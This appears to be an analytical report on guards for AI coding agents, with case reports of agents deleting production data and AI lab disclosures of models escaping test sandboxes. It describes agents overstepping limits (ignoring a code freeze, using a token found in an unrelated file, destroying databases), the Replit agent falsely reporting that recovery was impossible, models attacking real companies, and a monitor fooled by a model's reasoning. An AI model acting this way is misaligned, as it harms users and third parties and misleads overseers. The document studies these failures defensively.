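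But Git restores only what someone has committed. A folder under version control may still contain a week of uncommitted work, or a local database that the team told Git to ignore. OpenAI advises users to work on a separate branch, start with no uncommitted changes and commit often. A user who skips these steps gets the more permissive setting without the means of recovery that justifies it.

### Hard gates

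A hard gate blocks an action however the user or the agent words the request. In Claude Code, for example, sandboxed commands can't write to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings, because a command that edited them could give itself more access. Users can't exempt individual files from this protection, and can remove it only by turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions. Claude Code's proxy also blocks connections to any host on the user's list of denied hosts, whichever permission mode is active.

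Organizations can set gates that their own staff can't override. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a setup in which engineers can choose a read-only or project-only sandbox for Codex, but not full access. The network rules block a public text-sharing site, allow OpenAI's own addresses, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. A second model can answer some approval requests in the user's place, but OpenAI says this changes the reviewer without granting permission, so the limits on files and network access stay the same.

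Some gates depend on labels supplied by tool developers. Codex always asks for approval before it calls an outside tool labeled as destructive, but this rule doesn't apply if the tool's developer forgot the label.

Other gates search the agent's text for particular commands, but the same command can be written in many ways. Claude Code has a list of commands that may run outside the sandbox, and an entry for the container tool Docker matches only calls that begin with that name. It doesn't match a script that starts Docker or a call that uses Docker's full file path. This is harmless for a list of exceptions, because unmatched commands stay in the sandbox. A ban that worked the same way would be easy to bypass by accident, since the agent might put the banned command in a script for ordinary reasons. A rule on the Git server avoids this weakness if every deletion has to pass through it.

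Administrators can also overestimate how much they have locked. In Claude Code, an organization's on-or-off settings override a developer's. But Claude Code merges lists from both, so a developer can add entries unless a separate lock prevents it. The list of commands that run outside the sandbox has no such lock, so developers can still run Docker outside the sandbox even when their company requires it for everyone.

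### Unwanted actions inside granted permissions

All these guards check an action against a permission, but a user may not approve of every action the permissions allow. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. A credential that covers only the user's own jobs would protect colleagues' jobs. But if the user had three jobs running, no credential could show which one the user meant, because the user is allowed to cancel all of them.

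Environment guards can't fully prevent harm through access the agent needs for its normal work. Anthropic warns that an agent that can write to a project can still damage its code, and that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read. Narrower permissions reduce the number of such actions, but removing every permission that could cause harm would leave the agent able to do very little useful work.

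Some of these actions also have effects that no backup can undo. In another incident on Anthropic's list, an agent prepared to share a script for debugging by posting it on a public code-sharing service. The user could delete such a post later, but not any copies that other people had made. An email can't be unsent once the recipient has read it. A backup also can't undo harm to third parties, such as the customers in the theory section who received a release without the deleted code.

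Unapproved spending is a less obvious example. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. It created a $375-a-month database meant for large companies, along with duplicate storage accounts and app services, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

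The guards in this section would have done little about it. The agent was already working in a development environment, so keeping it away from production would have changed nothing. A sandbox would have had to let the agent contact Azure to do its task, and the agent needed a credential that could create databases. There was nothing to restore from a backup, and deleting the database would have stopped further charges but not returned the money already spent.

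A more specific guard, such as a limit on the size of database the agent could create, could have helped, but an administrator would have had to think of the problem in advance. Microsoft Learn recommends budgets with alerts. At $375 a month the database cost about $12.50 a day, so an alert at $20 would have gone off on the second day. An alert doesn't stop the spending, but it could have cut the loss to a few tens of dollars if the developer had read it. The bill grows even when nobody uses the database because, as Microsoft Learn explains, Azure charges for reserved computing capacity.

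Better judgment would have been the more direct remedy. The developer had authorized a database but would almost certainly have refused this one. If a minute of the developer's time is worth $1, then under the rule from the theory section, the agent should have asked first unless it was more than 99.95% sure of approval. It had no basis for that confidence because it hadn't looked up the price or the size of the data. Checking these two facts would have helped more than knowing the developer better.

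Excessive provisioning seems to be rare, or at least rarely reported. Al Hasan and Biswas put only 2 of 547 confirmed incidents in this category. They collected the incidents from public issue trackers, so the count misses users who paid a bill without connecting it to an agent.

### Whether the guards are worth the friction

Anthropic complains that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, and the list of tools that break in Claude Code's sandbox supports this. Docker doesn't work in it. Most database clients fail because they try to connect directly instead of through the proxy. On macOS, Git fails when it connects to a server over SSH, a common method of secure login, and command-line tools for managing cloud services may fail too. For most of these, Anthropic suggests running the tool outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access.

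Several of these tools can do serious damage. A database client can delete live records, and a cloud tool can delete a whole server. The sandbox works best for tasks such as editing files and running tests, where version control already makes many mistakes easy to undo. Exceptions can also allow more than they appear to. For example, Docker often takes its instructions from a file in the project, so an agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then have Docker carry them out outside it.

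Sandbox developers reply that sandboxes remove more friction than they add. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives the main benefit as fewer interruptions to Claude's work, since users don't have to approve commands that can't do much harm. OpenAI's *Sandbox* argues the same for Codex, and adds that users no longer have to rely only on the agent's intentions, because the limits hold whatever the agent intends. The argument is sound for work that stays inside the limits.

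Anthropic also argues that engineers should contain an agent through its environment before trying to steer the model. Its best evidence comes from an internal test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check on the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outside address or hiding the credentials would have prevented the leak. The test is strong evidence for containment when the user has been deceived, but weaker evidence when the agent is overeager, because the user's words then often do contain a clue that the action is unapproved.

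Anthropic has also had to loosen its own containment. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component was allowed to make exceptions. But any fault when the virtual machine started made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved the local connectors outside, partly because some needed to reach databases on the user's computer. Anthropic believes moving the loop reduced security very little. It now relies on administrators to decide which connectors to allow.

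Claude Code's newer way of handling network access is another compromise. In auto mode, Claude can attach a list of required hosts to a command. The classifier gate reviews the list, and the proxy opens those hosts for that command only. Nobody has to configure each host in advance, but a model's judgment now decides where the boundary lies, so the sandbox no longer protects against a mistake that the agent and the classifier share. For an agent that has to reach a production server, a credential whose limits the server enforces is a firmer boundary.

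## Case reports of deletions in 2025 and 2026

Replit and Railway, which host other people's apps and databases, tightened their guards after an agent deleted a customer's data. Most reports of these deletions come from the people who lost the data or from the vendors, and each side has reasons to blame the other. When their accounts disagree, the vendor's later changes are often a good clue to which guards were missing.

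### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for SaaStr on Replit by "vibe coding", which means describing the app in ordinary language and letting an agent write the code. SaaStr says the work took more than 100 hours.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody could change the code. By SaaStr's count, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report, standing instructions in a file also required the agent to get explicit permission before changing anything and to show every proposed change first.

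During the freeze, the agent got empty results from some database queries and concluded that the database was empty. It then ran a command that changes a database's structure to match the code. The command wiped out records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production at the time, so a command issued during development reached the live data. SaaStr admits it had never suspected this.

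The agent then falsely wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. A rollback also reverses database changes, according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, and Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. The recovery tool had worked all along, but SaaStr writes that the agent's false statement nearly kept Lemkin from using it.

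Accounts differ on how serious the loss was. SaaStr describes live business data in a production database. According to heise, Lemkin also said that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that he lost about 100 hours of work in the accident.

Many news stories quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This explanation is weak evidence about the cause because the agent gave it afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and had just been wrong about the backups. The command it ran and the missing records are better evidence.

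The case also provides little evidence about approval prediction. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times, so it didn't need to predict whether he would approve, but it acted anyway. More detail about his preferences would have added little to those warnings.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on July 20, TechTarget reports. Most of the fixes Replit announced changed the environment. The company separated development and production databases, began work on staging environments (rehearsal copies of the live system), and improved its checkpoints so that users could restore one with a single click. Another fix gave the agent access to the right internal documentation, which Masad said it had lacked, so that it would describe the recovery options correctly.

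Replit also announced a planning mode, in which the user can discuss the app without the agent changing anything. It counts as a guard only if the harness, rather than an instruction to the model, keeps the agent from editing.

Only the separate databases would have prevented the deletion. Better documentation would have helped in the hours afterwards. The planning mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during the freeze, but SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze, and considers the lack of an enforceable freeze a problem on all vibe coding platforms. None of the fixes made the agent more likely to obey an instruction. According to heise, Lemkin advises being completely sure which data an agent can touch and assuming that it will touch it.

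### Gemini CLI and Kiro

In the same month, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, destroyed product manager Anuraag Gupta's files while trying to move them. According to his account, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, a command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

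On Windows, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist renames the file instead. The agent therefore gave every file the name of the missing folder, and each file overwrote the one before it. Only the last file survived, according to the AI Incident Database. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the moves, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

Better approval prediction would not have helped here, because Gupta wanted the agent to move the files. A sandbox that let the agent work on those files would also have let it overwrite them, and a person reviewing the commands would have seen ordinary move commands. The agent could have avoided the loss by checking that the folder existed, and a copy stored elsewhere would have allowed the files to be restored.

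Amazon's case involved an outage rather than lost data. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, its cloud division, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and recreate it, causing a 13-hour outage. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's tools had an operator's permissions without mandatory peer review and had caused at least one other outage.

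GeekWire reports that Amazon disputes the cause, blaming a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and arguing that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. Amazon calls the claim of a second event entirely false and says the December disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Last Week in AWS, which mocks Amazon's rebuttal, adds that the disruption was in mainland China and that Kiro had torn down and replaced part of a production environment.

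Both explanations can be true, because the role permitted the action and the agent chose it. They also point to the same gap, which Amazon addressed after the outage by making peer review mandatory for access to production. That is a hard gate where a person makes the decision. Whether to call this an AI failure matters for Amazon's reputation but makes little difference to the remedy.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

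*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, in February 2026. The agent was moving the community's infrastructure with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. Using an out-of-date state file, the agent ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which deleted the database and its automated snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. Tom's Hardware identifies the agent as Claude Code and says it deleted two and a half years of records.

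One reader who commented on that story had had a similar accident and responded with a 25-line file of destructive commands that Claude must never run. The file is loaded at the start of each session and again whenever the agent condenses its working text. Replit's agent also had a file of standing instructions. Such a file may well make accidents rarer, but nothing outside the model enforces it.

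### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the disk that holds a database.

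To do this, the agent used an access key, a Railway token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it removed the production database and the backups attached to that volume. His newest usable backup was three months old, so he spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

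Crane wrote this account while Railway was still investigating, and it describes three months of reservations as gone. But Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane says he created it to add and remove custom web domains and had no warning that it could also delete volumes. He adds that every Railway token has full power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account-wide access, the broadest of several levels. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

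These descriptions probably refer to the same token, with one giving its purpose and the other its scope. The disagreement is over whether Crane could have made a safer one. Railway's narrower tokens cover a single workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab does not describe any that allow domain changes while forbidding deletions. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume. But if Crane needed to manage his live service's domains, he would probably have needed a token with access to production, and by Railway's description that token could also have deleted the volume.

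They also disagree about the backups. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Either way, Crane could not restore them without Railway's help.

Crane had also given the agent rules. When he asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one that told it never to guess and another that forbade destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the second rule did not literally cover it. Before acting, the agent failed to make the simple prediction that a user who forbids risky Git commands would also object to losing a disk.

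But the agent also wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging. If that was its actual mistake, a more careful agent might have asked Crane whether it could delete a staging volume. Crane could reasonably have agreed, and he would still have lost the production database.

### Railway's fixes and their limits

Before this accident, Railway delayed customers' dashboard deletions by 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Another post by Abdelwahab shows how easily such a gap can arise. The code it describes deletes a volume immediately if the setting for delayed deletion is off, or if the request lacks certain details, such as the user's identity. A safer design would delay the deletion whenever any of those details is missing.

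Railway's staff knew of the gap before the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer's post doesn't mention an agent. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. When Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive replied that it should not have been possible and that the company had tests for it.

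After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and the backups. It also recommends its own connector for agents. The connector uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connector makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Crane's agent bypassed Railway's tools and called the API directly, and another agent could do the same if it found an old token on the user's computer. The delay is a stronger safeguard because it also applies to direct API calls.

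In addition to changing the environment, Railway offers instructions for agents on how its platform works and what to check before deploying. These are meant to improve the model's judgment.

The delay still has limits. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, but a small company that loses a volume at five on a Friday afternoon has only until five on Sunday to notice. The delay also protects only the volume, not data deleted by a command inside a database. In May 2026, a business on Railway lost its production tables to such a command and had no backup of its own. The reply on Railway's forum was that the company's safeguards did not cover commands inside the database (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer, who did not mention an agent either, objected that Railway's post about PocketOS had implied more protection than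 customers have.

These forum posts give Amazon's argument some support, since people with broad permissions evidently delete the wrong things by hand too. Abdelwahab argues that agents are still different because a person usually knows why they are running a command, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift, and that agents tend to keep going after a mistake rather than stop and ask for help. Both companies could be right, and both responded by restricting access or making deletion slower.

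### July to October 2026

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent tried to compare two versions of the database's structure with a tool called Prisma. For this, Prisma needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database.

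*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from old files. Two tables disappeared because the old files predated them. Part of the data was restored from backups and other sources. The command's name contains the word "diff", which normally means a harmless comparison, so a user who saw it in a permission prompt could easily have approved it.

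Unlike Replit's agent a year earlier, this one stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Two cases are too few to show a trend in honesty, but a prompt, accurate report at least lets the user start recovery sooner.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) describes two posts from the same month about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A Brazilian developer wrote that it had deleted an entire production database, and the investor Matt Shumer wrote that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Short posts like these show that such accidents happen with more than one company's models, but they leave out most of what an engineer would need to know, such as which permissions the agent had.

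In August, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. While trying to delete a backup copy that it thought it had put in the wrong place, the agent deleted the developer's whole profile folder. It seems to have mistaken the real folder for a temporary one because it was using a Unix-style shell, which writes the folder's path differently from Windows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The developer wrote of losing an entire drive, but the command named only the profile folder.

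A month later, a developer had Claude Code repair software for analyzing stock-options data. The work included rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links to folders elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live files, and deleted files there. The accident also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that its history was unrecoverable, and other developers criticized the lack of a remote copy.

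TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that 48,218 files were deleted in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. Nobody watching the screen could have intervened in time to save much. The story is based on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so it is weaker evidence than the cases in which a vendor confirmed the loss.

Both accidents happened on Windows. Claude Code's sandbox, which would have limited where the agent could write, does not run there natively.

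In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. It cited unnamed sources who said the production company had given the agent access to its server. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved. Both Aftonbladet and TV4 say the edit was lost, and TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, called the failed backup the big problem. The production company still had the raw footage and could re-edit the series, but the launch slipped into 2027.

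TV4 has a reason to prefer a less embarrassing explanation, but its finding comes from an investigation, while the newspaper relied on anonymous sources, so it is safer not to count this as a deletion by an agent. The case still shows how easily an untested backup can fail, regardless of who deletes the original.

### What the agents misjudged

| Case | What the agent misjudged | Guard missing or bypassed | What the user had said beforehand | What restored the data |
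|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | That the database was empty and it could change the structure | No separate production database | Change nothing without permission | Replit's rollback |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | That the new folder existed | No usable copy of the files | Move the files to a new folder | Nothing |
| Kiro, December 2025 (Amazon blames permissions) | That it could delete and recreate a live system | Overly broad role, no mandatory review | Not reported | No data loss reported; the outage lasted 13 hours |
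| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | That Terraform's state file was current | The snapshots disappeared with the database | Carry out a migration | A snapshot held by Amazon's support staff |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | That the volume belonged only to staging | Token with account-wide access, no delay on the API | Never guess; no destructive Git commands unless requested | Railway's own backups |
| Personal website, July 2026 | That the production database could serve as a scratch copy | No test database or read-only access | Run commands and fix problems independently | Backups and other sources, in part |
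| Home directory, August 2026 | That the profile folder was a misplaced backup | No limit on where it could delete | Back up the computer | No recovery reported |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | That links were ordinary folders | Links from test to live files, no remote copy | Rebuild a testing environment | Nothing reported; the Git history was unrecoverable |
| Television edit, October 2026 (TV4 denies AI involvement) | Disputed | The backup failed | Not reported | Nothing; the company re-edited the raw footage |

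Excluding the television case, the table has eight accidents. In five of them, the agent was mainly wrong about a fact: whether a folder existed, whether a state file was current, what a command would do to a database, or what a path or link referred to. The user might well have approved the action as the agent understood it. For example, most people would agree if the agent asked to delete a backup that it had put in the wrong place.

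Such errors weaken the case for both approval prediction and permission prompts, because both depend on the agent's description of an action, which was wrong in these cases. Better judgment could still have helped, but mostly by making the agent check its facts. Listing a folder's contents takes about a second. If the owner of a deleted profile folder loses 20 hours, or 72,000 seconds, checking first is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than one such loss in 72,000 deletions.

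Asking for approval first would have been most likely to prevent the damage in the Replit, Kiro and PocketOS cases. The Replit agent had standing instructions to ask but did not follow them.

### Whether the guards held up

Kaya and colleagues conclude from the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases that instructions did not stop the agent and that a layer it could not reach saved the data. This is accurate for those three cases, but all of them involved databases hosted by another company. In the Gemini CLI, August and September cases, agents destroyed files on a user's own computer, and the reports describe no similar recovery. The agent could reach nearly everything on the machine, including the Git history that the user might have used to undo the damage.

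These cases were selected because an agent went ahead with something destructive, so judgment failed in all of them. Whatever was supposed to prevent the deletion also failed in all of them. Only the recovery varied, so the cases are better evidence about backups than about whether guards prevent more accidents than judgment does.

None of the later cases involves a production database protected by Replit's new separation. This is some evidence that the separation works, because the cases cover about 15 months after Replit announced the change, and journalists eagerly report such accidents. But this reasoning could be circular, because whenever an agent deletes production data, one can say that separation was not really in force.

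A fairer test is whether a separate environment existed when the agent started work, and in two cases one did. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, and the September agent was rebuilding a testing environment. The first could still reach production through a token with access to everything, and the second through links to live files. A test environment evidently protects production only if its credentials and storage are separate too, and a busy owner can easily overlook one token or link.

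Backups had a similar weakness. Five of the eight accidents involved a backup, snapshot or version history that could have restored the data. In three of the five, the same accident removed or damaged it: DataTalks.Club's snapshots, PocketOS's volume backups and the Git repository in September. The assumption in the theory section was that half of bad deletions would also remove the backup when the agent's credential could reach it. Three in five is not a usable estimate of that rate, because people whose backups work restore their files and usually have no reason to write about it.

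Amazon restored DataTalks.Club's data from a snapshot that DataTalks.Club did not control. Railway recovered PocketOS's volume after a very public complaint, but earlier that month a Railway employee had told another customer that the same kind of deletion was permanent. Customers who rely on a provider's private copies can't know whether those copies exist or whether staff will use them.

Guards can also fail because of bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading. Crane was in a dispute with Cursor when he compiled this example, but the company's admission makes it fairly credible.

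Vendors mostly responded to these accidents by changing the environment, but this is only weak evidence that such changes work better than improving the model. Railway controls its own API but did not train Claude, so it could add a delay to deletions within days but could do much less about the agent's judgment. Replit's agent also ran on an Anthropic model, according to heise.

The models also changed between cases, from Claude 4 Sonnet at Replit to Claude Opus 4.6 at PocketOS and Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026. Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model on offer. Stronger models still make such mistakes, but these cases can't be used to tell whether they make fewer per task, because people were also giving agents more work and more access.

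Like most case reports, these almost never describe prevented accidents. One exception is *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a complaint that meirelon posted on Railway's forum in August 2026. The customer had repeatedly tried to delete a volume through the API and the command line. Each time, Railway reported success, but the volume stayed in the list because it was in the 48-hour window that Railway had introduced after the PocketOS case. The customer wanted the volume deleted and posted only because the guard looked like a bug.

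## Case reports from AI laboratories: test environments that were not sealed

The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database on the mistaken assumption that it was working only in staging. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed similar but more serious accidents, in which models under test acted on other organizations' systems from environments that were supposed to be closed. These reports are better evidence about causes than most customers' accounts, because a laboratory has full transcripts and can rerun a model from any point with different evidence. But the laboratories are describing their own products and mistakes, and Anthropic revised its explanation within six weeks.

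### The July account

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

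All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude's prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained data from the company's live database. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before the library removed it, and the model went on to access a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model compromised a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real. The two organizations that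 Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its prompts had said there was no internet, so the models could arguably have reasonably treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the model that stopped was the newest of the three.

### What the September analysis changed

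In September, Anthropic published a much longer analysis and reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated and that Claude was reckless in pursuing its task. It also regrets making such strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had written.

Researchers found evidence of bias by showing the output of each command in Mythos 5's run, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly labeled the evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognize a real system when it saw the evidence fresh, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* oversimplifies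 the incidents when it says that the environment misled the model and the model believed it.

Researchers also edited the transcript just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Its behavior changed only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. It then never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

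Better approval prediction alone may not be enough to prevent unapproved actions, because a more accurate estimate of what the testers would approve helps only if the model acts on it. Mythos 5 often wrote that its target might be real and carried on.

Opus 4.7 made a different error. It wrote that the company was real, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. Adding a record of the company's age as further evidence that it was real therefore made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in 67% of those replays, compared with 69% of unedited ones. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading without changing anything. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model evidently responds to a lack of authorization when someone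 points it out, but it raised the question on its own in only 1.5% of replays.

The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. In another experiment, they told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command to quit didn't work. A working way to quit takes little effort to add to the environment, and it might have prevented at least that incident.

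### How often other models did the same

Anthropic then simulated these situations and tested eight models in them. In one test, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the permitted scope. Researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another test used ordinary software, data and operations tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

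| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action (capture-the-flag) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (other coding work) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did far better than Mythos 5 on the capture-the-flag test, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The improvement is clearer in the other test. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because the automated auditor that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behavior.

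Whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test, it had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it believed the infrastructure was real but decided that the people or programs it met were bots or actors. The models were right that they were in a simulation, so the test can't show how they would treat a system they took to be real.

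### How trust in a guard can weaken judgment

A model has good reason to be less careful in a sealed environment. Its actions can't reach anyone, so the loss from a bad action is close to zero, and under the act-or-ask rule from the theory section almost any level of confidence is enough to go ahead. But if the seal is broken and the model still believes it is intact, the model will be careless when its actions can do damage. Failures of the guard and of the model's judgment are therefore not independent.

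The research model provides the most direct evidence for this. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the environment was real, the model backed off in every replay. It never backed off when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated.

Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Researchers paused its run at different points and asked about real-world harm. Shortly after choosing its plan, it usually acknowledged the possibility, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It may have continued because it thought the internet was fake, or it may have adopted that belief because it was already committed to continuing. In the second case, the prompt's false assurance would have been an excuse rather than a cause, but in both cases it made the harmful action easier to justify.

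This behavior can also occur when testers give a model internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did so with Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute didn't know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Presenting an exercise as fiction could therefore have the same effect as telling the model that the environment is sealed.

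The same belief can also disable a second safeguard, Anthropic's monitor, which is a model that reads transcripts after a run and looks for sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution. The monitor caught the research model only because that model acknowledged the harm in its reasoning. Running the monitor both ways would probably catch more, but it would also cost more.

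Opus 4.7 relied on the guard in another way, by treating the absence of a barrier as permission. An agent that reasons like this will exceed its authorization wherever someone has left a gap in the guards. Ordinary users often leave such gaps. For example, a developer who lets an agent inherit all their credentials rarely means for it to use them all.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It paused cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training while it added more layers. Now, when a model probes its sandbox aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation.

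Outside testers who run unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow similar practices. By default, they use a sandbox with no internet access and confirm before every evaluation that it is offline. Before the real runs, they have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision. They also check that each exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.

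The easiest change is to the wording of prompts. Anthropic now recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the sandbox leaks and the claim becomes false. The effect of an instruction can fade, though. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so one sentence at the start is a weak substitute for a closed network.

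Models can also escape from a closed network. OpenAI's models did so in July through a previously unknown software vulnerability, whereas Claude had only used a connection that was open by mistake. Anthropic took the OpenAI escape as a reason to harden the sandbox itself. It is running more tests in which unreleased models try to break out, so that engineers can patch the weaknesses these tests reveal.

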